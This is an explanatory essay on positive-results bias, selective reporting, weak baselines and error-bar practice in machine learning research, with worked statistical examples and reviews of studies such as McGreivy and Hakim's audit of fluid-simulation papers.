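# Positive-results bias and weak error reporting in machine learning research, and what they mean for safety reporting at AI developers

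## What a machine learning paper reports and what can go missing

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn to do a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems). A typical paper proposes a new method and presents experiments in which it beats older ones. Papers about methods that did not work are much rarer, partly because of positive-results bias: researchers are more likely to write up results that favour a new method, and reviewers are more likely to accept them.

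Other sciences share the tendency. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers from several disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007, which found that over 80 per cent of those published after 1999 reported positive results. Machine learning deserves separate attention because many of its researchers go to work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety at these companies depends on people reporting that a safeguard failed, a test was inconclusive or a model nearly did damage. It is not obvious whether people trained to publish successes can run organisations whose safety depends on reporting failures. A researcher who leaves failed experiments out of a paper may still promptly tell a colleague about a failed safeguard. Answering the question requires first knowing what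 the research habits are, and they are easiest to see by following a single paper from the first experiment to the last correction.

"Error reporting" has two senses here. Uncertainty reporting means stating how much a measured result could vary, for example with error bars. Mistake reporting means disclosing that something went wrong, in a study or in operation. A team can do either without the other. It can publish careful error bars around a number that a software bug produced, or disclose the bug without ever having run the experiment twice.

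### From an idea to several hundred runs

Suppose a doctoral student thinks that a change to the way an image classifier learns will make it more accurate, and she trains networks to find out. In each training run, the computer starts a network from random numbers, works through the training examples many times and adjusts the network slightly after each batch. The order of the examples is also random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models with different accuracies. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an extreme case in which Pham and colleagues trained a small network called LeNet5 16 times with the same settings and got accuracies between 8.6 and 99.0 per cent. Most networks vary far less, but even a spread of one percentage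 point is a problem when the claimed improvement is half a point.

Hyperparameters are the settings the student picks before a run, such as the size of each adjustment, and hyperparameter tuning is the search for the settings that give her method its best score. She measures that score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, because a network can do well on examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. A benchmark is a dataset and scoring rule that many research groups share. Her baseline is the existing method she has to beat on that benchmark.

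By the time a method works, a researcher may have made several hundred runs, including early versions that failed, settings that made training collapse, and variants that she dropped after a week. Almost all of these stay in the file drawer, the stock of completed experiments that nobody publishes. Much of this material belongs there, since a run that crashed because of a typing error teaches a reader nothing. But readers need to know how many runs there were to judge the winning score, because the best of 200 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the underlying method is no better. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, which the computational linguistics conference gave its authors in 2021, lists what a full account would contain: the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, the rule for choosing among settings, and summary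 statistics such as the mean and variance.

In its 2026 paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments did, and gives "failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper" as an example. Authors can answer this question fully and honestly without describing any of the failed experiments.

The test set can also lose its value at this stage. If the student checks her test score after every change and keeps whatever raises it, she is tuning the method to the test examples, and they no longer stand in for new data. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information from the test data has reached the model or the choices behind it, and readers can't detect it from the final table.

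### Choosing what to report

NeurIPS allows nine pages, figures included, so the student has to choose what to report, including which random seeds. If she ran her method with ten seeds and reports only the best three, the average in her table is too high. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of training methods that limit what a model can reveal about any one person's data, uses the term "seed hacking" for picking the few seeds that give a new method its best results. In the study's simulation of this practice, the results for both the "proposed method" and the "baseline" were drawn from the same 500 runs, so any apparent improvement came from the selection of seeds.

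A weak baseline can lead to the same outcome less visibly. If a student spends three months tuning her own method and perhaps an afternoon on the older one, the comparison measures effort as well as merit. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, 93 per cent of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims rested on weak baselines.

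The standard for beating a baseline is often loose too. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes a common argument in which researchers print the best number for each test in bold and present their method as better because it has more bold numbers. Error bars would help readers judge such comparisons. NeurIPS asks for them, or for equivalent statistical information, but accepts a justified "No", for example because computing them would take too many resources. It also wants authors to state whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is about 45 per cent of the standard deviation. A reader who mistakes an unlabelled standard error for a standard deviation will think the results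 less than half as variable as they were.

Suppose the student's method combines a new learning rule, a different network layer and extra image processing. In an ablation, she removes one part and measures again to see what it contributed. If she never removes the image processing, nobody can tell whether the learning rule in her title contributed anything. Musgrave and colleagues found this problem across metric learning, a subfield in which researchers train networks to place similar items close together. Researchers had changed several things at once relative to older baselines, including layers and optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the network), and had credited the gain to the metric learning idea. Raff and colleagues treat this as the seminal example of an unfair comparison making effects look misleadingly large.

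The researcher's evidence is that one method improved two networks on one benchmark, but in the abstract she may write that the method improves image classifiers. This is overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence reported for it. Overclaiming usually leaves out the conditions under which the result was obtained. She may well believe the broader claim, so overclaiming need not be a lie.

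### Review, reuse and correction

Peer reviewers can check an argument, ask for another experiment and compare the claims with the tables, but they cannot see the runs that a paper leaves out. They also work under heavy load. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 valid submissions, of which it accepted 5,290 (24.52 per cent). The chairs acknowledge that this scale makes decisions noisier, partly because less experienced people handle more of the papers. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Reviewers may miss awkward results that a careful author puts in the appendix, because NeurIPS does not require them to look at supplementary material.

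In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS lists "Negative Results" as one of five types of contribution and sets a high bar for both significance and originality. The result has to rest on deeper analysis, change how the field approaches an important question, and run counter to a popular belief. There is a fair reason for this bar, since machine learning researchers produce thousands of failed experiments and most are uninteresting. But it leaves no obvious place for the routine finding that a plausible idea made no difference, even though publishing that finding would save the next student three months. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, add that writing up a negative result takes time from other work and earns few citations.

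After a paper is published, other groups build on it and can repeat its flaws. Liu and colleagues traced an example in multi-label prediction, where a model assigns several labels to each item. An early paper had applied a method to a new task without re-tuning its hyperparameters, and later papers used that untuned version as their baseline. According to Raff and colleagues, once Liu and colleagues tuned the baseline properly, none of the later methods improved on it.

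A reader who finds such a problem has few places to report it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to attach an erratum, and no way to make authors withdraw their work. They give the example of a 2024 paper on a new optimiser that claimed to beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the authors had tuned the older optimiser badly, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the research community would not value a publication about it. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they rely partly on anecdotes like this, since peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication is scarce. Their paper appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the conferences they criticise.

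Official practice supports them in part. NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short period after the conference. IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many conference proceedings, was stricter in a reply quoted in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), a post on a statistics blog. It called proceedings a "snapshot" of what the conference distributed and said there is no mechanism for correcting them. Other publishers do accept corrections. The archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics processes revisions, errata and retractions, as described in *Requesting Corrections*, and PMLR (2023), a publisher of machine learning proceedings, invites readers of one volume to submit fixes through its public code repository. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes in its review of publication bias that even retracted papers often continue to collect approving citations.

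### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Someone who wants to check the student's result can rerun her code on her data, write their own code from the description in the paper, or test her conclusion under new conditions, with different images or a different experimental design. Authors call a result "reproducible" after any of these checks, and the formal definitions of the term conflict.

| What the checker does | Raff and colleagues | Desai and colleagues | Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams |
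|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on their data | reproducibility | dependent reproducibility | neither of their two terms |
| Writes new code from the paper | replicability | independent reproducibility | replicability |
| Tests the conclusion with new data or a new design | replicability or adaptability | direct or conceptual replicability | reproducibility |

Desai and colleagues cite a review by Gundersen that found no agreed meaning among 34 definitions and interpretations of these terms. They also cite a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32 per cent of respondents said they could tell the main terms apart. Even careful authors can be inconsistent. Raff and colleagues define adaptability in their table as a test by the original authors, but in their text as a test by a different team. A workable convention is to use "reproduction" to mean obtaining a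 paper's reported result again, to say each time whether the checker used the authors' code or new code, and to treat tests under new conditions separately.

Rerunning a paper's code and reimplementing its method catch different faults. Rerunning the code shows whether the files are complete and whether they yield the published number. It will not expose leakage on its own, because code with a leak will return the same inflated score. Desai and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Just and colleagues that reported 91 per cent accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Verstynen and Kording examined the method and found that Just and colleagues had in effect fitted their choice of brain features to the test data. The paper was retracted. A fresh implementation can expose a step that the paper never described, though it may also fail only because that step is missing.

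A result can pass both of these checks and still mislead. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in medical images. The networks did very well on test images from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data, but markedly worse on images from elsewhere. They could identify the source hospital with more than 99.95 per cent accuracy, and so could exploit differences between hospitals in how common the disease was. Rerunning the experiment on the original data would not have revealed this. Most counts of how many machine learning papers pass a check cover only reruns or new implementations, which is partly why the counts differ widely.

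### Selective reporting and fraud

Selective reporting means that authors report some results and leave out others, depending on how the results came out. Fraud requires intent to deceive, as when someone invents data or knowingly conceals evidence against a claim. Readers can't easily tell the two apart, because a table looks the same whatever the reason for leaving out a run. A student who drops a seed because the run crashed is cleaning up her data. If she drops it because the run lost to the baseline, and knows that the average will now mislead, she is close to deception.

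Most of the losses described above can happen without a researcher knowingly misleading anyone. She may tune her own method longer than the baselines because it is new and keeps breaking. She may stop experimenting when the numbers look right, as most people do, and leave out the failures because a nine-page paper has little room for them. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they push the published result in one direction, so hiring honest people does not remove the bias.

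Schaeffer and colleagues collect a wide range of disputes. Some concern plain mistakes. An influential OpenAI paper on training models from human feedback gave a supposedly exact formula for how far a model's output shifts when one generates several answers and keeps the best, but later work showed that the formula was only a loose upper bound. Other disputes concern assumptions. Several papers predicted that generative models would degrade rapidly as they trained on the output of earlier models, and critics replied that the experiments had discarded all the human-made data, which no developer would do. Schaeffer also alleges that contrary evidence was deliberately suppressed in one conference submission, although he and his colleagues warn that each of their anecdotes probably has two sides.

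Conference sanctions mainly target misconduct. NeurIPS can reject all of an author's pending papers for plagiarism or for colluding with reviewers, inform the author's employer, and revoke a paper's publication status for a breach of its code of ethics. These sanctions do little about selective reporting by researchers who chose which three runs to publish and sincerely believed the results.

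## How failed experiments stay unpublished

A failed experiment may stay unpublished because the researcher never writes it up or because reviewers reject the paper. A doctoral student whose new learning rule loses to the baseline will often not write it up, since doing so takes time and earns few citations. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes students and early-career researchers as reluctant to report negative results when they expect reviewers to want a state-of-the-art score, meaning the best result yet published on a benchmark. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) suspect that the need to publish regularly also leads researchers to choose projects that are unlikely to fail, so that some risky ideas are never tried.

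In a social science study, Franco and colleagues followed up experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results, those in which the expected effect did not appear. According to ZME Science, a popular science site, 65 per cent of null studies stayed unwritten and 20 per cent appeared in a journal, while roughly 60 per cent of studies with strong results were published. On those figures, researchers wrote up 35 of every 100 null results and published 20 in journals, so most of the loss came before peer review. Reviewers may still have contributed to that loss, because researchers may have abandoned the other 65 expecting rejection.

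Machine learning conferences tell reviewers to judge novelty, significance and relevance, which are all hard to gauge. Karl and colleagues argue that a better score has become a convenient substitute for these criteria. They admit they have a stake in the matter, since reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results.

There is some evidence that reviewers don't simply favour positive papers. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) compared 5,453 accepted and 14,974 rejected papers from ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), NeurIPS and other conferences. Each paper had a stance score, which was low if the paper mainly criticised existing methods and high if it mainly offered improvements. Strongly negative papers were accepted more often than average, very positive ones slightly more often, and those in between less often. But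 criticising other people's methods is different from reporting that one's own idea failed. Karl and colleagues make the same distinction, and think that negative results about existing methods are better regarded than negative results about new ones. The student's failed learning rule is a result of the second kind. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) acknowledges that it is hard to separate how many such results go unpublished because of authors and how many because of reviewers.

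### What readers lose

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 help. Their experiments show a gain for 80 per cent of the ideas that help and 5 per cent of those that don't. On average, this produces 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones. If only successes are published, readers see 12.5 improvements, of which 36 per cent are false.

Publishing the other 87.5 results would show readers how rarely ideas of this kind work, so they could be more suspicious of each success, although it would not make any of those 4.5 gains real.

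A larger share of published improvements is false when several teams try the same idea without knowing of each other. Suppose five teams each test all 100 ideas, and an idea is published if it succeeds for any one team. A good idea is almost always published, because the chance that all five teams miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A useless idea is published with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. That gives about 10 real gains and 20.4 false ones, so 67 per cent of the published improvements are false.

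| What readers go by | Real gains | False gains | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, successes only | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Five teams, any one success | 10.0 | 20.4 | 67% |
| Five teams, all results public, at least three successes | 9.4 | 0.1 | 1% |

The last two rows are based on the same experiments. If all five teams published, readers could see that most of the false gains came from ideas that had worked for one team and failed for the other four. A good idea would produce that pattern less than 1 per cent of the time.

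These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If half of all ideas helped, only 6 per cent of a single team's published gains would be false. If weak baselines raised the rate of false gains from 5 to 20 per cent, a single team would publish 18 false gains for every 8 real ones, which is worse than the five-team case. The calculation also assumes that the teams' results are independent, but teams that share a benchmark and copy each other's code will sometimes make the same mistake. Three successes out of five are then weaker evidence than the table suggests.

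Duplicated work is common. Karl and colleagues cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image networks that separate groups developed in parallel. People know about the overlap because both networks succeeded. If both had failed, a third group could have started the same project the following year.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for unreported failures in research that uses neural networks to simulate fluids. Physicists describe fluids with partial differential equations, which relate changes in quantities such as velocity and pressure across space and time. Standard numerical solvers approximate the solutions, and more accurate solutions take longer to compute. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them faster.

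McGreivy and Hakim began with researchers they knew in the area and searched their publications since 2016. They then went through every article that cited either of two key papers, and added each eligible article's co-authors to their list. By April 2023 they had 258 names and 358 candidate articles. Of these articles, 82 met their criteria, mainly that the article used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. The search was informal at first, and they acknowledge that they may have missed articles with few citations.

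Of the 82 articles, 76 (93 per cent) claimed to beat the standard numerical method, four claimed to do worse, and two reported similar or mixed performance. McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 wins came from fair comparisons. They required the two methods to have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the numerical method to be efficient for the problem. Researchers often break the accuracy requirement by timing their network against the highly precise solver that generated its training data. That solver could also run orders of magnitude faster at lower accuracy, so the measured speedup may come from the difference in accuracy rather than from the network.

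Sixty of the 76 articles (79 per cent) failed at least one requirement, two were doubtful and 14 passed. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article met a requirement, they passed it. They also emailed every article's authors to ask for corrections, received 15 replies, six of which disagreed with them, and changed six of their verdicts. They reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the numerical solver beat the network. The most cited article in the review claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to seven times in the rerun. Another network went from 24 times faster than the standard method to ten times slower. They mainly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems for the reruns, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole group.

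Weak baselines explain many of the reported wins, but not why so few papers report losses. To look for unreported failures, McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that is well known to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. In all 60 cases, the researchers had run a standard solver to check their accuracy, so they must have noticed how much faster it was. Only seven articles mentioned the speed comparison, and only five did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles claiming a win, 61 (80 per cent) reported it in the abstract.

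The contrast between the two groups is somewhat unfair, because an article had to report a speed comparison to enter the first group. Even without that contrast, it is striking that 53 of 60 articles did not mention the slowness. Some researchers may have thought it too well known to mention. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias rather than proof.

The 79 per cent figure should not be applied to machine learning as a whole, because McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of the problem to causes specific to the field they reviewed. Machine learning researchers often know little about numerical solvers, and specialists in numerical analysis do too little benchmarking. At NeurIPS the baseline is usually another neural network, which authors and reviewers understand much better. The other causes they name are that researchers make many choices after seeing their results, and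 that journals and conferences reward positive results. Those conditions hold across machine learning, so the same kind of bias probably does too, but this review can't be used to estimate its rate.

### Positive results in other sciences

The usual point of comparison is *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), for which Fanelli took papers that reported having "tested" a hypothesis and counted how many found support for it. The share rose from 70 per cent in 1990 to 86 per cent in 2007, according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (2015). That paper also cites a clarification that the absolute number of negative results did not fall, which makes Fanelli's title a little misleading.

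Fanelli's *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010) found positive results in 84 per cent of 2,434 papers, ranging from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in computer science as in space science, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.95 to 4.37, so the two fields may not differ. Fanelli's method suits modern machine learning poorly. Deep learning researchers often run experiments without first stating a hypothesis, as *HARK Side of Deep Learning* points out, and their papers would seldom enter a sample like Fanelli's.

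A high share of positive results may mean that failures go unpublished, or that scientists are good at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) tested the second explanation in psychology by comparing standard papers with registered reports, for which reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 standard papers, 96 per cent supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of 71 registered reports.

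The two groups may have tested different hypotheses. A psychologist who doubts a famous finding has good reason to choose a registered report, since a failed replication will still be published. Leaving out direct replications narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96 against 50 per cent, according to the preprint of the same study. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) closely matched registered reports with standard ones and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Researchers may still save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which could explain some of the gap. But the 96 per cent is hard to explain unless negative results were being filtered out. If psychologists' experiments detected real effects 80 per cent of the time, as in the invented example, only 80 per cent of papers would be positive even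 if every hypothesis were true.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) searched the abstracts of papers that six major artificial intelligence conferences accepted between 2021 and 2025. Between 20 per cent and more than 50 per cent of the abstracts mentioned the state of the art, depending on the conference. This is not a count of positive results, because the search misses an author who writes "our model performs best" and can include one who writes that state-of-the-art models fail.

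*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) comes closer to a direct count by using a prompt to sort papers by outcome. A paper is positive if its authors explicitly claim an improvement on earlier work, and negative if the method fails to beat its baselines or the results are marginal or inconclusive. Because the sorting relies on authors' claims, a win over a badly tuned baseline counts as positive.

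McGreivy and Hakim counted how often abstracts in their own subfield mentioned positive and negative results. They collected the 400 articles that cited one prominent paper and kept the 232 whose abstracts described results as good or bad. Of these abstracts, 220 (94.8 per cent) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

### When a failure is worth publishing

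Karl and colleagues argue that publishing some failures would save other groups from repeating them and put interesting ideas in front of people who might make them work. They do not want most papers to be about failures, and they accept that the average paper with an improvement is likely to have more impact than the average paper without one. Studying a failure helped in the 1990s, for example, when Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, learned so badly from distant events. Their analysis led to a new design that avoided the problem. This example is a good argument for studying the failures of established methods, which reviewers already tolerate, but a weaker one for publishing the student's failed learning rule.

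*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues her case more directly. It says that leaving failed experiments unpublished once made sense because finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment, but that publishing them is now worthwhile because large language models can search such records easily. The argument is conceptual, and the paper proposes experiments without running them.

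*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) reports a test of an automated research agent on three wave-simulation tasks. The agent solved none of them unaided, one when given records of past successes, and all three when given records of past failures. The failure records helped because a method that works on one wave equation may break down on a related one, and they warned the agent where this happens. With only three tasks, the evidence is little more than anecdotal.

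The main objection to publishing failed experiments is that a failure may show only that the researcher tuned the method badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that a small improvement can equally come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of datasets, so both problems call for better experiments. That is fair, but it is harder to show that a method can't beat a baseline than to show that it can. A researcher needs only one setting where the method wins a fair comparison to show that it can, but she would have to rule out every setting she didn't try to show that it can't.

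*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes an experiment that would have led to a false negative result if the researchers had stopped at their first comparison. They studied a detector for faked images with extra components that analyse an image's frequencies. At first the detector appeared to do worse than the baseline, but the deficit disappeared when they changed the training recipe. Once both sides used matching recipes, the extra components made no detectable difference.

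How much readers learn from a failed experiment depends on what they expected and how good the test was. In the invented example, 90 of the 100 ideas were useless. When one of the 100 fails, the probability that it is useless rises only from 90 to about 98 per cent, so the conclusion is reliable but readers learn little from it. If experts think an idea has an even chance of working, a failure raises the probability that it is useless from 50 to 83 per cent. If poor tuning means that the experiment detects only 40 per cent of real gains, the same failure raises that probability only to 61 per cent.

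This arithmetic fits the criteria researchers propose for publishing a failed experiment. Karl and colleagues ask for a surprising result, careful experiments, usable code and an analysis of why the method failed. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* proposes that researchers examine other plausible explanations, and that the finding change what the community understands or does next. To meet these criteria, the student would have to tune her learning rule as thoroughly as the baseline, use enough seeds to detect a gain of the size she hoped for, and test whether the reason she expected the rule to work was wrong. That would probably take more work than publishing a small improvement.

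*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also opposes publishing everything. It separates failures caused by a flawed method from sound experiments with a negative outcome, and adds a third category for cases where nobody can tell which it was. It gives the example of a computational experiment that did not converge, possibly because of an implementation choice.

### Workshops and preregistration

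Researchers have created several places for negative results, mostly workshops alongside the main conferences. Computer vision researchers held their first in 2017. NeurIPS has hosted *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, which devoted its 2023 edition to the failures of large general-purpose models and was still active when Karl and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. Language researchers had the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*. An online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little recent activity, and a data-mining publication's special issue on unexpected results had no successor. A more recent NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning ran a debunking challenge, which Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams welcome as a way to reward people who test common beliefs.

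A workshop gives the student somewhere to send her paper, but a workshop paper helps her career less than one in the main conference. Some proposals require less of her. Karl and colleagues suggest that successful papers include a short account of what did not work, as Redmon and Farhadi's influential 2018 paper did. They also want the winners of machine learning competitions to describe their failed attempts, since winners are sure of publication and have nothing to lose by it. The organisers of iWildCam, a 2022 competition, explicitly encouraged this.

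Researchers who preregister a study publicly record their predictions and planned experiments before they begin, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards. NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, which Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) count among "small initiatives with few submissions compared to the main conferences". They note that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and cite a survey in which researchers said that it made projects longer and more stressful but recommended it overall.

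Karl and colleagues think that preregistration has not caught on partly because machine learning moves fast and researchers need to change their plans as they work. The student could hardly have registered several hundred exploratory runs in advance, but she could still register the final comparison by fixing the baseline, tuning budget, seeds and test set before she sees a score.

Two proposals would build this kind of commitment into peer review. Karl and colleagues suggest that authors first submit a paper without its results, so that reviewers judge the idea and the experimental design, and then add the results for a second decision. This limits reviewers' bias toward positive results, but researchers who already know that an idea failed may never submit it. McGreivy and Hakim want conferences to accept registered reports before the experiments are run and to guarantee publication, whatever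 the results, if the authors follow the plan. Researchers would then have little reason to withhold a failure. Both schemes need two rounds of review, but conferences are short of capacity for one. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026.

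## How the choice of runs and baselines inflates a result

Suppose the student's new learning rule is exactly as good as the baseline. Both methods have a true score of 70, meaning the average over a very large number of training runs, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. She runs her method ten times and reports the best run, then runs the baseline once. The best of ten runs scores 71.54 on average, so she can expect to report a gain of about 1.54 points over an equally good baseline without making up any numbers.

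A single run scores above 71.5 only about 7 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. The best of her ten runs will also beat the baseline's single run in 10 of 11 such comparisons on average, because all 11 runs come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest.

The false gain grows with the number of runs she can choose from and with how much they vary. These figures assume normally distributed scores:

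| Runs to choose from | Expected best score if the standard deviation is 1 point | Expected best score if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| 50 | 72.2 | 81.2 |
| 200 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

If she reported the mean of ten runs for each method, the expected gap would be zero. Each mean would have a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 points, and the gap between them would have a standard error of √2 × 0.32, or about 0.45. A gap of half a point would still appear fairly often, but in either direction. A reader who mistook her 1.54 points for a difference between two such means would think it was more than three standard errors from zero, which is normally strong evidence that two methods differ.

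### Error bars on a short test

Scores also depend on which questions are in the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets half of a 30-question test right, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 32 to 68 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would require 2,500 questions.

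Two models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. If the scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of one score. On the 30-question test, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points with no correlation, 9 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 4 points with a correlation of 0.9.

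Repeating the runs does not remove this error. If the student runs both models ten times on the same 30 questions, she averages out the luck in the runs, but all 20 scores still depend on the same choice of questions. An error bar is therefore useful only if it is labeled with the kind of variation it covers.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading language, computer vision and medical imaging conferences between 2017 and 2021. Most gave single scores without variance or error bars. Authors fairly often called a method "significantly better", but most did not report a statistical test.

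### Random seeds in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and small early differences can make two training runs diverge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that a misleading split can occur but doesn't measure how often.

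Researchers at the time rarely used enough runs to guard against this. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of one standard deviation at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 17 runs of each method. For an improvement of half a standard deviation, the number rises to about 64.

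Some researchers also selected among the few runs they had. Henderson and colleagues call reporting only the top runs "not uncommon" and cite published examples. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a search for the best random seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats the choice of seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem, because the more seeds a researcher compares, the more likely one is to look good by chance. It also reports that a single trained agent's scores vary from game to game, so the seed that looks best may simply have had easier games.

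The advice to researchers has since changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instructional text, cites Henderson and colleagues and warns, "A single lucky seed is not evidence." It tells readers to run several seeds and save enough information to repeat each run.

Results can vary between seeds even when each run is repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), researchers trained an agent to hover in a robot simulator, using one seed for five runs and different seeds for another five. Better software had made each run repeatable, so the learning curves from the first five coincided, while those from the other five spread out substantially. Five identical runs amount to one observation, so only the runs with different seeds indicate how the method usually performs.

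### Unequal tuning budgets

Choosing the best of many hyperparameter settings inflates a score much as choosing the best seed does, except that a good setting usually stays good when rerun. The higher score may therefore be real, but it is a mistake to credit the new method for a gain that came from a longer search. Suppose two equally good methods have scores that vary across settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, then compares the best score from each, she can expect the new method to lead by about 3.3 points.

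Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that which model wins a comparison can depend on how long researchers search for good settings. They tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. In a comparison of three ways to represent words, each did best with a different amount of computing time: less than two hours, up to a day, or about ten days.

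They proposed that authors report the expected best score from *n* trials, for every *n* up to the number they ran. This needs no new experiments. Suppose five trials scored 60, 64, 66, 69 and 71. For a budget of one trial, the expected score is their mean, 66. For a budget of two, it is the expected value of the higher of two scores drawn at random from the five, with repeats allowed. The chance that both draws are 69 or less is (4/5)², and the chance that both are 66 or less is (3/5)², so the higher score is 69 with probability 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28. Weighting each of the five scores by its probability of being the higher gives an expected best of 68.2, whereas the usual table would report only the 71.

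Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, the same trial can be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. If the two trials have to be different, the expected best rises to 68.7. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative, but the five researchers who had proposed the original estimate later compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimate can still be less accurate in any one case if it varies more. Both the biased and unbiased estimates are far more informative than the single best score.

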